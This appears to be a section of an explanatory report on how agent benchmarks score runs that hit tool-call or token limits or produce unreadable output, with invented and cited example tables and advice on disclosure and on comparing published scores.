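Some unreadable calls are the model's fault. The rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats a call with missing or invalid arguments as misuse by the agent, since a tool that rejects such a call is working correctly. That seems right when the model was given the correct format and didn't follow it, but not when the template and the parser use different formats.

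Nemotron's case lies in between. The server parsed the tool calls in 202 of its 277 replies, so the model usually used a recognized format and occasionally used another. AGIBenchmark ends a run at the first reply without a readable call. A harness that sends a reminder instead, as Inspect does, might have recovered many of these runs. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores, as their rules required, but attributed them mainly to the mismatch with the server. They also repeated their pooled comparisons without Nemotron and found almost no change.

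### A table for reporting

The table below has one row per model and uses invented numbers. Each model attempts each of 300 tasks once, and the harness forces an answer whenever a run reaches the tool-call limit. Harness faults are runs that still failed after one rerun for reasons outside the model, including runs that ended because the template and the parser didn't match.

| Model | Voluntary submissions, right | Readable forced answers, right | Unreadable forced answers | Harness faults | Missing-as-zero | With fallback | Completed-only |
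|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 189 of 270 (70.0%) | 6 of 24 (25.0%) | 6 | 0 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| D | 168 of 210 (80.0%) | 27 of 72 (37.5%) | 12 | 6 | 56.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| E | 171 of 285 (60.0%) | 1 of 5 (20.0%) | 10 | 0 | 57.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |

C and D score the same with the fallback, but they would suit different users. C submits an answer on its own for 90% of the tasks and D for only 70%, but the answers D submits on its own are more often right.

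The first two scores count harness faults as wrong, and D had six of these faults. If it had got all six tasks right, both its scores would be two points higher, which would put it ahead of C with the fallback and ahead of E without it. Those six runs are therefore worth investigating. The evaluator should also check the parser, because the harness couldn't read ten of E's 15 forced answers. Even if all ten were right, though, E would stay third with the fallback.

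Few publications include the data needed for such a table. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited the code of 50 popular projects for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Most often, the code dropped failed runs without showing how many.

### What to disclose

The table needs a description of the procedure that produced it:

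- **The limit and its unit**, along with every other limit that could end a run first. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives a limit of 30 turns, a budget of 16,384 tokens, and timeouts of 240 seconds per step and 1,200 seconds per task.
- **The final message**, word for word, and anything the agent learned about the limit beforehand. *RECLAIM* (2026) prints its final instruction and the note that the harness adds when the budget has run out.
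- **Retries**, both for invalid answers and for failed runs, and which attempt counts. In *Async-RBench*, a rerun takes the place of the original run and doesn't enlarge the denominator.
- **The parsers** for answers and for tool calls, with the template and the versions of the software.
- **The denominator**, with the number of tasks assigned, the number scored and the reason for any difference. *CRM-Agent-Bench* states that each of its 16 reported runs has a valid grade on all 555 tasks.

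The wording of the instructions matters because the benchmark's can conflict with the harness's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, found such a conflict in AssistantBench, a set of web search tasks. The benchmark's instructions told agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but the harness's told them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. As a result, some models' explanations of why they had no answer went to the grader as answers.

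*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a broader minimum standard that also covers the exact model, costs, repeated trials and archived records of the agent's actions. If an evaluator can publish only one thing beyond the score, the most useful is probably a file with one line per run that gives the task, how the run ended, the budget used, the answer and the grade. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (2026) recommends separate labels for a wrong answer, a run that hit its cap and a run that never started. A reader can calculate any of the three scores from such a file.

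### When the limit turns out to be too low

Evaluators sometimes learn that a limit was too low only when they see the results. If they then raise it and publish only the new scores, they hide a decision made after seeing the outcome. Opoku and Banahene (2026) handled this well in *CleanScore*. They tested whether five models did better on published questions than on rewritten versions, which could mean the models had memorized the published ones. Their registered plan allowed 320 tokens per answer on school mathematics problems, and the two Qwen models hit that cap on 30% and 41% of the questions.

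They first reran the Qwen models with 768 tokens. For the other three models, they calculated worst-case bounds from the existing results, but these were too wide to be conclusive. For one model, the advantage on published questions could have been anywhere from −24.5 to +25.8 points. They therefore reran these three models with 768 tokens as well. Before each rerun, they wrote down what would change, and they reported the new results alongside the registered ones.

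| Model | Score on published questions, 320 tokens | Answers that hit the cap | Score on published questions, 768 tokens | Answers that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.0% | 11.3% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 72.0% | 25.3% | 86.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 29.8% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 47.5% | 14.5% | 48.5% | 2.0% |

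The study's conclusion that no model did clearly better on the published wording was the same under both limits, presumably because the cap affected both versions of a question about equally. A ranking of the models would have changed, with Qwen2.5-7B moving from third place to first.

The reruns also used a parser that accepted answers in a box, a format the Qwen models tended to use, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens. Rescoring the 320-token outputs with the new parser would separate the two effects. Opoku and Banahene considered the second rerun adequate if at most 1% of answers hit the new cap. SmolLM2-1.7B missed this threshold, and they reported its rerun as only partly adequate.

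It is better to discover that a limit is too low before the main evaluation. Zhu and colleagues saw in development runs that their output limits cut off successful work, so they raised the limits before freezing the protocol.

### Comparing two published scores

A published score measures a model in a particular harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks to one shared harness and compared the results with the original ones. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, GPT-4o had originally led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%. In the shared harness, GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7%. The agents used about nine of their 20 allowed steps on average, so the step limit was probably not the main reason for the reversal. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format.

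The effect of a limit can also depend on the harness. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, and found a gap of about 20 points under the standard time limits. Most of the gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long, so it was mainly due to Terminus-2 being slower. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

A reader who wants to compare two published scores can proceed as follows:

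1. Check that both use the same version of the benchmark and the same tasks. Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed some agents' scores by up to 12 points. If the versions differ, compare only results on unchanged tasks.
2. Check the harness and the limits. If either differs, the scores compare two complete systems, and the difference can't be credited to the models.
3. Find out how each publication counts runs without a voluntary submission. If the counts are available, convert both scores to the same rule.
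4. If the rule or the accuracy of the forced answers is missing, add up the two systems' shares of runs without a voluntary submission and compare the sum with the gap between the scores.
5. If the order survives, check whether the gap is also larger than chance would explain.

The fourth step works because switching between missing-as-zero, completed-only and fallback scoring can change an agent's score by at most its share of runs without a voluntary submission. If the two agents' shares add up to less than the gap between their scores, their order is the same under all three rules. This doesn't hold if wrong answers carry a penalty, if one score counts the best of several attempts, or if only one of the agents got a warning about the limit.

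Masters and colleagues report results for two systems that used the same version of GPT-4o to attempt 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent left 50 tasks (10.0%) without a patch, and Agentless left four (0.8%). Agentless led by 15.6 percentage points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were excluded. The shares of tasks without a patch add up to 10.8%, which is less than either lead, so no treatment of the missing patches could put SWE-agent ahead.

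Suppose one publication gives model F a score of 48% with forced answers and reports that 15% of its runs reached the limit. Another gives model G a score of 44% and counts missing answers as wrong. If F's forced answers were also counted as wrong, its score could be anywhere from 33% to 48%, so the reader can't tell which model leads. The number of correct forced answers would settle this, so it is worth requesting from the evaluators.

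If G's publication gave neither its rule nor its number of capped runs, the four-point difference can't be interpreted. The same applies whenever the fallbacks differ or are unknown and the gap is no larger than the possible share of capped runs. That share can be large, as with the search agent Tongyi-DR, which left 38% of its runs unanswered. A 60-point gap would probably remain under any fallback, but published comparisons are rarely that clear.

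Running both models in one harness avoids most of these problems. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks.

### One headline number or several

A single score is easy to remember and compare, and a leaderboard needs a way to rank its entries. Publishing several scores also lets developers advertise whichever one ranks their model highest. In the invented table, C's developer could truthfully claim first place under missing-as-zero scoring, and D's developer could do the same under completed-only scoring.

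But a single score hides differences that matter to users. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent gets zero on web benchmarks whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. They also found two systems that scored within two points of each other on a set of web tasks, although one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. An agent that does nothing can also get a perfect score for avoiding forbidden actions. Nemotron-3-nano completed none of AGIBenchmark's 24 tasks under standard conditions, but it scored 100% for respecting the rules.

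The best compromise is for the evaluator to choose a rule for scoring capped runs before the runs start, based on the intended use, and to report one headline score with the share of capped runs beside it. "65%, with 28% of runs capped" takes up little more room on a leaderboard than "65%", and readers can see from it when to check the full table.
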